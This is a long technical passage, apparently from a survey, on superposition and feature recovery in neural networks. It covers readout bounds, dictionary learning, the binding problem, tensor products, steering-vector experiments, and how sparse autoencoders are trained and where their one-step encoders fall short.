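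This width is enough if features use random directions, as above. Interference from k active features can be the sum of k overlaps, so each overlap must stay below ε/k to keep the total below ε. The number of dimensions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted overlap, so for a fixed ε it grows as k².

The lower bound is harder to prove because a readout need not use the feature's own direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" with the weights (1, −0.75) still gives zero for "happy". Garg and colleagues therefore consider the table of dot products between every feature's readout weights and every feature's direction. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a table cannot have ones on its diagonal and only tiny numbers elsewhere if m is small. The same holds for any large enough subset of the features, so some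 feature's readout weights have dot products larger than ε/k in absolute value with the directions of at least 2k other features. At least k of these dot products have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together.

Adding a bias and a ReLU after the weighted sum does not help here. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, where the weighted sum only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so it cannot separate cases that a threshold could not. In the toy models, the ReLU helped because it reduced the average error on sparse inputs, which is a much weaker requirement than being correct on every combination of features.

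A language model may not need to handle every combination either. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes random directions and a set of k active features chosen independently of them. Without noise, dot products then estimate all n values to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

The width now grows with k instead of k². The table compares the results for k = 20 and n = 100,000. The last two rows use a tolerance of 0.5 and random directions.

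| Readout | Must work for | Dimensions | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | every combination | 170 | ignored |
| One linear map | every combination | 1,100 (lower bound) to 4,600 (upper bound) | ignored |
| Dot products | every combination | 74,000 are enough | included |
| Dot products | a given combination, with 99% probability | 2,700 are enough | included |

The constants matter, since 74,000 dimensions are hardly fewer than the number of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a million features with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions if they are read by optimization and 20,000 if they are read linearly, and they note that a typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. Their figures also leave out the constants, so they are good evidence of how the two requirements scale but not of how many features a particular model can hold.

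Vompa's result depends on the set of active features being independent of the features' directions. But in the word experiments, related words had similar directions and also occurred together, so their interference was not random.

### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can miss a feature that the layer holds, as the example of two features in one dimension showed. This becomes more likely as more features are active at once. A probe that works well on familiar inputs can also fail on new combinations of features, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested with artificial data. For instance, the training data might contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3 together. The probe can then learn to rely partly on feature 2 to detect feature 1.

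In the smaller tests, with up to 500 features, linear probes were right on about 83 percent of the new combinations. A method that learned the directions and then solved an optimization problem for each input reached 92 percent, and the same optimization with the true directions reached about 97 percent.

The encoder of a standard SAE is also a one-step readout, so it may miss features that a slower one would find. Vompa added refinement steps to the encoder, each of which corrects the estimates using the still unexplained part of the activation vector. On the image model CLIP, 16 steps raised the share of variance explained from 70 to 76 percent. On the language model Qwen3-4B, refinement did not help. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased prediction loss by 0.13 with the refined encoder and by 0.10 with the one-step encoder. Matching pursuit, which picks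 one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution, reduced the increase to 0.04. The right slow method seems to depend on the model, and a better reconstruction does not by itself prove that the latents match features.

For many everyday properties, the choice of readout makes little difference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B for eight text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. Linear probes on the raw activations had an accuracy of 95.6 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the optimization method. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so we don't know how large the difference would be on unfamiliar combinations.

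### Learning unknown directions

All these readouts start from known directions or, for a probe, from labeled examples. Someone studying a trained network usually has only activation vectors and must infer both the directions and the values. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data. Without further assumptions, infinitely many fit, because we can mix the directions and undo the mixing in the values. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, though the order and scale of the directions remain arbitrary. For example, doubling a direction and halving its feature's values gives the same activations.

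Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that a dictionary must consist of the original directions if it is the same size as the original and rebuilds all the data with at most k active features per example. They assume that no two lists with k active features give the same activation vector, and that the data contain enough examples of every combination.

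When k = 2, for instance, examples with only features 1 and 2 active fill a plane, and examples with only features 1 and 3 active fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If feature 1 never occurred without feature 2, its direction could not be found this way.

In the proof, k + 1 random examples of every possible combination are enough. For k = 20 and n = 100,000, that is about 10⁸³ activation vectors. Learning may succeed with far fewer, but this theorem does not guarantee success for any realistic dataset.

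Hillar and Sommer also assume that we know n and k. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) removed this assumption in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If the directions are well-behaved and every combination of k features occurs with sufficiently varied values, no equally well-behaved dictionary can rebuild the data exactly with fewer than k active features per input. Any smaller dictionary must use at least 2k active features on some inputs. They compare this to coining a word for "tree by a sidewalk". The word is efficient when the two occur together, but describing a lone tree then takes a second word to remove the sidewalk.

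Features that always occur together remain inseparable. Hierarchies cause a milder problem. Suppose "dog" is active only when "animal" is. We can subtract some multiple λ of the "animal" direction from the "dog" direction and compensate by adding λ times the value of "dog" to the value of "animal". The activation vectors stay the same, and so do the inputs on which each feature is active, so the direction of "dog" is not unique.

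Peng and colleagues tested their theory with SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This suggests that many of the directions are not just artifacts of the chosen SAE size, but the researchers have not yet tested residual streams.

### When theory guarantees recovery

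Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combined results of this kind into a general argument that sparse coding can recover the features of a neural network. The argument needs several conditions, most of them doubtful for language models:

- **The activation vector is a linear function of the feature values.** Klindt and colleagues rely on a theorem about classifiers that reach the lowest possible training loss. It assumes as many dimensions as features, which leaves out the case that superposition is about. It also assumes dense feature values on a sphere, while compressed sensing needs sparse ones. Some properties, such as the pose of an object, may not fit a flat space at all.
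- **Few enough features are active for the width of the layer.** Nobody knows n or k for a language model, so nobody can check this directly.
- **No small group of directions nearly cancels out.** Random directions meet this condition, but trained ones are not random, and we would have to know them to check.
- **The features occur in varied combinations.** Text contains many properties that imply one another, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.
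- **The learning method finds the best dictionary and the best values.** The optimization problem has many solutions that are only locally best. O'Neill and colleagues also proved that the simple encoder of an SAE cannot achieve optimal recovery.

Learning the dictionary is difficult even on artificial data with a known, sparse and linear structure. In a test with 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a classical dictionary learning method needed only about 1,000 examples for its estimates to reach a correlation of 0.98 with the true values, whereas Hillar and Sommer's proof would require about 190 trillion. With 10,000 features, the correlation fell to about 0.3, although optimization given the true directions still achieved at least 0.95. SAEs also learned poor directions, and replacing their encoders with the slower optimization did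 not meaningfully improve the results.

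## Composition, or representing a thing as the sum of its parts

How many features a layer must hold, and how many are active at once, depends on how the network divides up its inputs. A red square can be one feature, "red square", or a combination of two, "red" and "square". In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a code local if it has one unit for each entity. Researchers came to call codes without this one-to-one match distributed, and often ranked codes on a scale from local to distributed. Spratling (2005) objected in *Local versus distributed* that these terms describe neural codes poorly. In an informal note also titled *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) replaced the single scale with two separate strategies, composition and superposition.

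### Thorpe's four codes

Olah's examples come from Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 described four ways for neurons to represent colored shapes. Each neuron is either on or off. With four colors and four shapes, there are 16 possible objects.

Thorpe's local code uses 16 neurons, one for each object. A later neuron computes a weighted sum of their activations and compares it with a threshold, so it can detect any set of objects if its weights are 1 for those objects and 0 for all others. For example, it could fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The layer can also represent several objects at once. However, the code does not generalize to new combinations of color and shape. If green triangles never appeared in training, the later layers have learned nothing about the green triangle neuron, even if they have learned about green squares.

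Olah uses this code to argue that a linear probe can detect a property without the network representing that property separately. A probe can detect "red" by adding up the four neurons for red objects, although the layer doesn't seem to have a feature for red.

The semi-local code has eight neurons, one for each color and one for each shape. It represents a green square by turning on the "green" and "square" neurons, which is composition. A later neuron can select any color, any shape, or a single pair, for instance by firing only if both "green" and "square" are on. But it can't select black circles and white triangles while excluding black triangles and white circles. Each object's weighted sum is a color weight plus a shape weight, so the sums for the first two objects have the same total as the sums for the other two. The first two sums therefore can't both be above the neuron's threshold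 while the other two are both below it.

In return, the semi-local code generalizes. If a later neuron has learned to respond to red squares and red circles through the "red" neuron, it will also respond to a red triangle the first time one appears. The number of neurons saved grows quickly with the number of properties. For objects with ten properties of four values each, a local code needs over a million neurons and a compositional code needs 40.

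Thorpe's highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each object. Olah calls this maximal superposition. The code again treats each object as a separate feature, and the patterns need not be related to color or shape. A later neuron can still select any single object, but if we assign the patterns at random, it usually can't select all four objects of one color. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the 16 patterns, and a weighted sum with a threshold can separate only 88 of these groups from the rest, so the chance that a neuron can select a given color is about 5 percent. The code also can't represent two objects at once, and the pattern for a new combination of color and shape doesn't indicate either one.

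Olah reads the remaining code, which Thorpe called semi-distributed, as a mixture of both strategies. The colors overlap on one group of neurons and the shapes on another. For example, green could be neurons A and B together, and square could be D and E. Six neurons are enough for the 16 objects if the colors have the following patterns and the shapes have similar ones on D, E and F:

| Color | A | B | C |
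|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later neuron can select green by computing A + B − C, which is 2 for green, 1 for white and 0 for red and blue. The code generalizes to new pairs of color and shape because the pattern for a color is the same for every shape. But the colors no longer combine with one another. If red and blue are both present, together they turn on all three neurons, which is the pattern for white.

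Some trained networks use codes of this kind. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes several small networks in which features share neurons through overlapping combinations. The paper recovers the complete computation of these networks from their weights, without examining activations.

We could also use two neurons for color and two for shape. This code needs no more neurons than the highly distributed one, yet a later neuron can select any one color, and the code generalizes to new pairs of color and shape. So the highly distributed code generalizes poorly because it represents the objects as unrelated, not because it uses few neurons.

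### Why the two strategies compete

A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible states, and Olah presents composition and superposition as two ways of using them. If n features can combine freely, each of their 2ⁿ combinations needs its own state, so the layer can hold at most m features. If the features never combine, each needs only one state, so the layer can hold about 2ᵐ of them, although retrieving them requires a nonlinear readout.

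Between these extremes, the number of features depends on how many can be active together. With 20 neurons, there are 1,048,576 states, and simple counting gives these upper limits:

| Features active at once | Maximum number of features |
|---|---|
| at most 1 | 1,048,575 |
| at most 2 | 1,447 |
| at most 3 | 184 |
| at most 5 | 42 |
| at most 10 | 21 |
| any number | 20 |

Sparsity therefore allows the two strategies to coexist. When only a few features are active at once, most combinations never occur, so their states can represent additional features. There is room for only about one feature per neuron if many features are active at once, because nearly every state is then in use. Colors are an easy case because a uniformly colored shape has only one color. The toy models that Olah helped to create show the same trade-off.

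These limits only ensure that no two combinations share a state, and a simple readout may still be unable to tell the states apart. For 100,000 features with up to 20 active at once, giving each combination its own state takes at least 272 on-off neurons. For n features with up to k active, this minimum grows roughly as k·log(n/k), as does the number of dimensions needed in compressed sensing, but a linear readout that has to work for every combination needs far more.

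In Olah's analysis, composition lets a network generalize to new cases and superposition lets it represent more features than it has neurons, but the network gives up some of one benefit to get more of the other. Some descriptions of distributed representations nevertheless credit them with both benefits.

Composition also makes it feasible to understand a network piece by piece. Twenty features that combine freely produce about a million states, but an analyst can understand these states by learning what the 20 features mean. If the network instead held a million unrelated items in superposition, the analyst would have to learn a million meanings.

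### Composition as addition

Thorpe's neurons are only on or off. For layers with continuous values, Olah later split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, which Hewitt (2026) quotes in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*:

- **Composition as addition:** the network represents a combination of features by adding their directions. For feedback in an informal style, it adds the directions for "feedback" and "informal writing style".
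- **Intensity as scaling:** the strength of a feature, or perhaps the network's confidence that it is present, determines how much of its direction the network adds. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, it adds less of the "Monday" direction.

In the formula h ≈ f₁·w₁ + … + fₙ·wₙ, the plus signs express the first claim and the feature values express the second.

Klindt and colleagues give an image example of the first claim. Adding an image model's activation vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for a picture containing both. This is surprising because the image generator and the image model are both highly nonlinear.

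Klindt and colleagues trace the idea to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 used the word "superposition" for this kind of addition. His term does not imply that there are more features than dimensions. According to Penn's lecture slides on Smolensky's paper, he gave two conditions for recovering the parts of a sum. One simple learning rule requires the parts to have perpendicular directions of length 1, while another only requires that no direction be a weighted sum of the others. Neither condition can hold for all the features when a layer has more features than dimensions, so recovery then depends on sparsity.

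### The binding problem

Even perfect recovery of the parts does not tell us which parts belong together. A picture of a red circle and a blue square has the vector

red + circle + blue + square

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same four terms as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, and therefore the same vector. This is called the binding problem, and choosing other directions or using a better readout can't solve it, because nothing in the vector distinguishes the two pictures.

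Bau's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024) describes an early example from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's work. Suppose one group of neurons represents a point's x-coordinate and another represents its y-coordinate. If the layer has to represent the points (1, 5) and (3, 2) together, the neurons for x = 1, x = 3, y = 5 and y = 2 are all active. The points (1, 2) and (3, 5) would activate the same neurons.

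Thorpe's local code does not have this problem because "red circle" has its own neuron. A network could similarly give each combination its own direction and store these directions in superposition. This would solve the binding problem, but the network would need many more features and would not get the generalization that composition provides.

The problem also arises with relations between objects. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same result whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the other way around.

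Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) is the classic demand for more structure. It compares connectionist models, which are built from neuron-like units, with the symbol systems that cognitive science had traditionally assumed. Both kinds of model have states that represent things, but only the symbol systems use a "language of thought", in which representations have parts arranged by a syntax and the meaning of the whole depends on those parts and their arrangement.

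One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main arguments for compositional structure is the systematicity of thought. People who can understand that the duck is on the capybara can also understand that the capybara is on the duck. A symbol system explains this because both thoughts use the same symbols in different positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist model either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a symbol system.

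Many researchers proposed connectionist models in reply, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these models met the challenge. For interpretability, the dispute over human cognition matters less than the narrower point that a plain sum cannot represent which part goes with which. A network that can tell the two pictures apart must therefore represent them in some other way.

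### Tensor products

*Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) first described a method of multiplying representations before adding them, and *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) developed it further. Each unit computes the product of one entry of a variable's vector and one entry of its value's vector. To represent several variable-value pairs, the network adds their products.

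For example, let shape be the variable and color its value, and give them these vectors:

- red = (1, 1) and blue = (1, −1)
- circle = (2, 1) and square = (1, −2)

The tensor product of red and circle contains every entry of "red" multiplied by every entry of "circle". We can write it as a table with the rows (2, 1) and (2, 1). For blue and square, the rows are (1, −2) and (−1, 2). Adding the two tables gives the first picture:

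| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 |

The other picture, with a red square and a blue circle, gives the rows (3, −1) and (−1, −3), so the two pictures now have different representations.

To find the color of the circle, we take the dot product of each row with the vector for "circle". The first picture gives 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 and 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. The result (5, 5) is five times the vector for red. In the second picture, the same calculation gives (5, −5), which is five times the vector for blue. This method is exact here because the vectors for circle and square are perpendicular.

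If each color and each shape had its own neuron instead, the table would have one entry for each pair, which is Thorpe's local code. Smolensky's method therefore includes the local code as a special case and also works when every concept is spread over many neurons.

The main drawback of the tensor product is its size. The product of two vectors with 4,096 entries each has 16.8 million entries and no longer fits into the layer. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later work, known as vector symbolic architecture, as a collection of tricks for avoiding this problem. A common one is to compress the product back to the original number of dimensions and accept some error when reading from it.

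Another method uses vectors of zeros and ones. To bind x and y, we rearrange the entries of y in a fixed way, then write a 1 wherever the result differs from x and a 0 elsewhere. For example, suppose x is 1100, y is 1010, and the rearrangement reverses the order. Then y becomes 0101, which differs from x in the first and last places, so the bound vector is 1001. Comparing 1001 with 0101 in the same way recovers x. Recovery is exact for one pair, but storing many pairs requires extremely long vectors.

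The evidence that trained networks use such methods is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative test on the image model CLIP and some signs of tensor-like structure in recurrent networks. They also mention reports that language models represent whether exactly one of two features is present, which is the basic operation of the binary method.

Tensor products would make it harder to search for features. With n features, there are n² possible pairs, and after compression each pair has its own direction. A thousand features would give a million directions. A sparse autoencoder might find latents for common combinations without finding their parts, and it would miss many rare combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which may be too rare to find even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are both common. They call such hidden representations dark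 matter. But if someone could factor the combined directions automatically, they would reduce to n features and a rule for combining them.

### Slots in the residual stream

Wattenberg and Viégas find another mechanism, additive matrix binding, easier to reconcile with transformers. It applies a different fixed matrix to each item before adding. With the matrices A and B, the first picture becomes

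A·(red + circle) + B·(blue + square)

The second becomes A·(red + square) + B·(blue + circle), which is generally a different vector. Each matrix acts as a slot that holds one object. The slots can share dimensions. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, A·red and B·red are nearly perpendicular, so a readout can recover the contents of either slot with a dot product. The slots are then in superposition, and adding more of them increases interference.

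The matrices can also represent nested structures. If a node in a tree has two children, we can represent it as M₁·(first child) + M₂·(second child), and apply the same rule to its parent. A transformer could represent a sentence by combining its phrases this way, but nobody had shown that transformers do when Wattenberg and Viégas wrote their survey.

An attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part, works somewhat like a slot. It multiplies information from one token by a matrix and adds the result to another token's residual stream. The match is inexact because transformers also contain nonlinear steps, each head's matrix passes on only part of the information, and the results from different heads are not necessarily close to perpendicular.

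Slots would create what Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Suppose a layer adds A times the previous token's vector to each token's own vector. If there are 10,000 features, a sparse autoencoder trained on the result should find about 20,000 directions, because each feature appears as w for the current token and as A·w for the previous one. An analyst who doesn't know A could mistake these two directions for separate features. A single matrix that mapped many latents' directions to those of other latents with similar meanings would be strong evidence for echoes.

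Echoes could also explain why the best direction for detecting a behavior sometimes differs from the best direction for changing it, as several research groups had reported. For example, a layer might record whether the current token is toxic along w and whether the previous token was toxic along A·w. A probe trained on the final word of each prompt, which is usually harmless, might use only A·w. Yet subtracting A·w might do little to make the next word less toxic if later layers rely more on w. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it.

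### Pointers and identifiers

A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so it doesn't have to represent every object in one sum. In the text "a red circle and a blue square", the vector at "circle" can carry "red" and the vector at "square" can carry "blue". The binding problem then arises only when a single vector has to describe both objects, such as a vector that summarizes a whole image. Because information is spread across tokens, some relations may be visible only when we compare the vectors of different tokens.

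In the language model BERT, researchers found a matrix M that reveals grammatical structure. If tᵢ and tⱼ are the vectors of two words in a sentence, the squared distance between M·tᵢ and M·tⱼ is close to the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training sparse autoencoders on the differences between token vectors to look for features that represent relations.

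Transformers may also store pointers, which record where to find something. The residual stream at one token could contain the position of another token, and an attention head could use it to fetch information from that token. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit that seems to work this way when a model tracks an entity's state.

Another possibility is that the model gives similar labels to tokens that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt found a part of the residual stream that seems to hold these binding labels. For example, "red" and "circle" might have one label, and "blue" and "square" another.

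The labels need not mean anything on their own, and could be practically random in each new text as long as different labels are far enough apart. A sparse autoencoder learns directions that recur across many texts, so it might learn nothing useful from these labels. The information in them would be another form of dark matter, because the model would use it but no single direction would correspond to it.

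Wattenberg and Viégas stress that their arguments about the search for features are conjectural and often rely on idealized cases. But the binding problem itself follows directly from adding vectors. If a network distinguishes the two pictures, a list of colors and shapes does not fully describe what it represents.

### One direction for four tasks

The binding problem shows that addition loses some information. Hewitt questions whether the two claims of linear composition hold even for a single direction or a simple sum. His experiments, published in November 2026, use steering vectors, which are the directions added in activation steering.

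He used four tasks. In one, the model had to write responses that another language model would judge negative in sentiment, for example when asked to describe a weekly visit to the corner shop. He trained the steering vectors by gradient descent to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities too much.

In the first experiment, he trained one direction v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁·v steers the model toward only the first task, adding α₂·v toward only the second, and so on for the other two. A larger multiple of v therefore produces a different behavior rather than a more intense version of the same one.

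In the second experiment, he trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers the model toward an unrelated third task, though it should produce both behaviors if composition were addition.

Ordinary neurons can produce such effects. Consider three ReLU neurons that all read the strength α of the same direction, and a later neuron that combines them as

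ReLU(α − 1) − 2·ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

The result is 0 at α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is 0 again from α = 3 onward. Four such groups with different thresholds could give four different responses to one direction. Sums can have unexpected effects for a similar reason. If v₁ and v₂ each contain a small amount of a third direction, their sum may cross a neuron's threshold even though neither does alone.

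An obvious objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects. The linear representation hypothesis describes the activation vectors a network produces from actual inputs, and it does not have to hold for every vector someone can construct. On this view, his vectors are unnatural, and researchers should instead use the directions of SAE latents, or the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text.

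Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural, since averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd objects. Vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and degrade the text less. He asks anyone who considers naturalness essential to define it and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

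One possible test is to count a steering vector as natural only if it keeps the activations within the range that real inputs produce. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle* (2026) notes that critics have faulted ordinary steering for leaving this range, because adding a vector can greatly change the length of the activation vector. Rotating the activation vector toward a concept without changing its length steers better on several benchmarks. Applying the test to Hewitt's direction would require checking whether ordinary text ever produces it at all four strengths. If it does, and the model's behavior changes in the same way, the evidence against the claim that intensity is scaling would be much stronger.

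The more conventional vectors have problems too. Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a steering vector represented a concept, breaking it down with an SAE should reveal the latent for that concept. The expected latent was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases, not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer. This undermines the assumption that a vector must represent a concept because it produces the corresponding behavior. It does not refute linear composition, because the fault could lie with the steering vectors or with the SAE latents and their labels.

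Hewitt objects to relying on linear structure in safety work, though he does not deny that networks contain a surprising amount of it or that some directions may be truly linear. A steering vector that makes a model more honest at one strength could do something unrelated at another strength or when combined with a second vector. Safety researchers would therefore have to test each intervention at the strength and in the combination they plan to use.

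## How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Finding the features of a trained network is an inverse problem, because a researcher sees only activation vectors and must infer both the features' directions and their values. Sparsity helps choose between the possible answers. For example, the vector (0.6, 2, 0.8) could come from a French text that mentions a dog or from a single feature in that direction. If the French and dog features also appear separately and at various strengths in other texts, two directions explain all the vectors, while a dictionary without them needs a new direction for nearly every mixture.

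### From images to language models

Sparse coding turns this preference for few active features into an optimization problem. It looks for a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and, for every activation vector h, a list of values z₁, z₂, … that together minimize the total over all vectors of

|h − (z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …)|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to it. The usual algorithm alternates between solving for the values of each vector with the dictionary fixed, which is called sparse inference, and improving the dictionary with the values fixed.

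Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding with more directions than dimensions in 1993, and Olshausen and Field proposed learning the directions from the data in 1996, according to the history in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The idea became influential in image processing. Klindt and colleagues trace how it came to be applied to language. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors and tested the result by asking people to find the word that did not belong in a group. People were right 57 percent of the time for the original coordinates and 71 percent for the sparse ones. Arora and colleagues proposed a theory in 2018 of why word vectors should be sparse sums of directions, and Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the activations of BERT in 2021.

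Sparse autoencoders replace the slow inference step with a small trained network. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained some on a model similar to GPT-2 in 2022. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used them on a small language model, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a single-layer transformer in much more detail. Most later designs modify Anthropic's.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The standard SAE, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, has an encoder that computes the value of each latent j:

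zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·(h − c) + bⱼ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

ĥ = c + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

Here eⱼ is the latent's list of encoder weights, bⱼ is its bias, and dⱼ is its decoder direction. The vector c is a constant offset that absorbs whatever all activation vectors have in common. Training minimizes

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The sum in the second term is called the L1 penalty. If training succeeds, each dⱼ estimates some feature direction wᵢ, and zⱼ estimates that feature's value. The loss does not guarantee this, because it measures only reconstruction error and the size of the latent values.

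The toy models used the same directions to store features and to read them. An SAE has separate encoder weights, so it can read a latent along a different direction from the one it writes. This can cancel interference, as when the probe for "cat" did not respond to "happy". Researchers choose the number of latents. For example, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used between 3,072 and 24,576 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

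### The training loop

Training needs no labels. The researchers choose a layer and a site within it, such as the residual stream or the MLP's output, and proceed as follows:

1. Run the language model on ordinary text and store the activation vector of each token. Shuffle the stored vectors, because vectors from the same passage are strongly correlated.
2. Take a batch of vectors, often 4,096, encode and decode them, and compute the loss.
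3. Adjust the encoder, the decoder and the biases by one step of gradient descent.
4. Rescale each decoder direction to length 1.
5. At intervals, revive latents that have stopped firing.

In the experiments of Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Gemma-7B, 300,000 such batches amounted to about 1.2 billion activation vectors.

The fourth step prevents training from lowering the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser. If we halve a latent's value and double the length of its decoder direction, the reconstruction stays the same but that latent's penalty halves. Repeating this would make the penalty negligible. An alternative to the fourth step is to multiply each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that this rescaling doesn't change the penalty.

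The fifth step is necessary because of dead latents. If a latent's weighted sum is negative on every input, its output is always zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent can't make it active again. Gao and colleagues, who call a latent dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live. The share of latents that die is also hard to predict. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained standard SAEs on one layer of Gemma-7B with various penalties and learning rates, the share of live latents ranged from 3 to 99.9 percent.

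The older remedy, resampling, periodically resets the weights of latents that almost never fire. Gao and colleagues instead start with encoder weights equal to the decoder directions, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. They also add a second loss that trains a few hundred of the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which gives the dead latents a gradient to learn from. With both changes, only 7 percent of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

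### Three directions and two active features

Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder can get the values wrong. Take the three directions from the toy models that have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose an SAE has learned these directions exactly, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has no biases. The table shows what happens with one and with two active features.

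| Feature values | Activation vector | Dot products | Latent values | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

As in the toy models, the encoder reads a single active feature exactly, but when two are active, it reads each as 0.5. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be.

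The activation vector contains enough information for a correct answer. As in the basis pursuit example, adding the same number to all three values leaves the vector unchanged. Latents cannot be negative, so the sparsest list that produces this vector is (1, 1, 0).

An iterative method can find it by encoding the remaining error and adding the result to the previous values. After the first pass, the error is (0.25, 0.43), whose dot products with the three directions are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5. Adding these and replacing the negative value with zero gives (0.75, 0.75, 0). Each further pass halves the distance to the correct values, so the first two latents reach 0.98 after six passes.

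Better encoder weights can't do the same in one pass. To read feature 1 correctly at any strength when it occurs alone, the first latent needs a bias of zero and weights whose dot product with w₁ is 1. To remain correct when feature 2 or feature 3 is also active, it needs dot products of 0 with w₂ and w₃. But w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the three dot products must sum to 0, whereas 1, 0 and 0 sum to 1. We could choose 1, 0 and −1, which would read feature 1 correctly when it occurs with feature 2, but the latent would be zero whenever feature 3 is as strong as feature 1.

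The amortization gap is the difference between what a one-step encoder achieves and what full sparse inference could achieve. The name comes from statistics, where amortizing means learning one rule for all inputs rather than solving a separate problem for each. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap exists whenever there are more features than dimensions, two or more features can be active together in any combination, and compressed sensing could recover them. As in the example, the gap arises because all the latents' weighted sums are computed from the same m numbers, so they cannot vary independently in the way the features do. The theorem does not give the size of the gap for a particular network, and a real network may never produce the difficult combinations.

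Speed is the main reason to accept the gap. In a test from *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on one graphics processor, compared with 13,000 for an iterative method. At these rates, a billion tokens would take about nine minutes with the encoder and about 21 hours with the iterative method.

A weak encoder may also be desirable. A network's layers read their input with weighted sums and simple activation functions, so Bricken and colleagues considered it implausible that the network uses features that only an iterative algorithm can find. A one-step encoder would then exclude directions that the network cannot read. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard this as an open question. The argument seems stronger for detecting features than for measuring them, since the encoder in the example correctly detects both features but gets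 their values wrong. O'Neill and colleagues also found that encoders with an additional hidden layer gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2 activations, which is some evidence against keeping the encoder as simple as possible.

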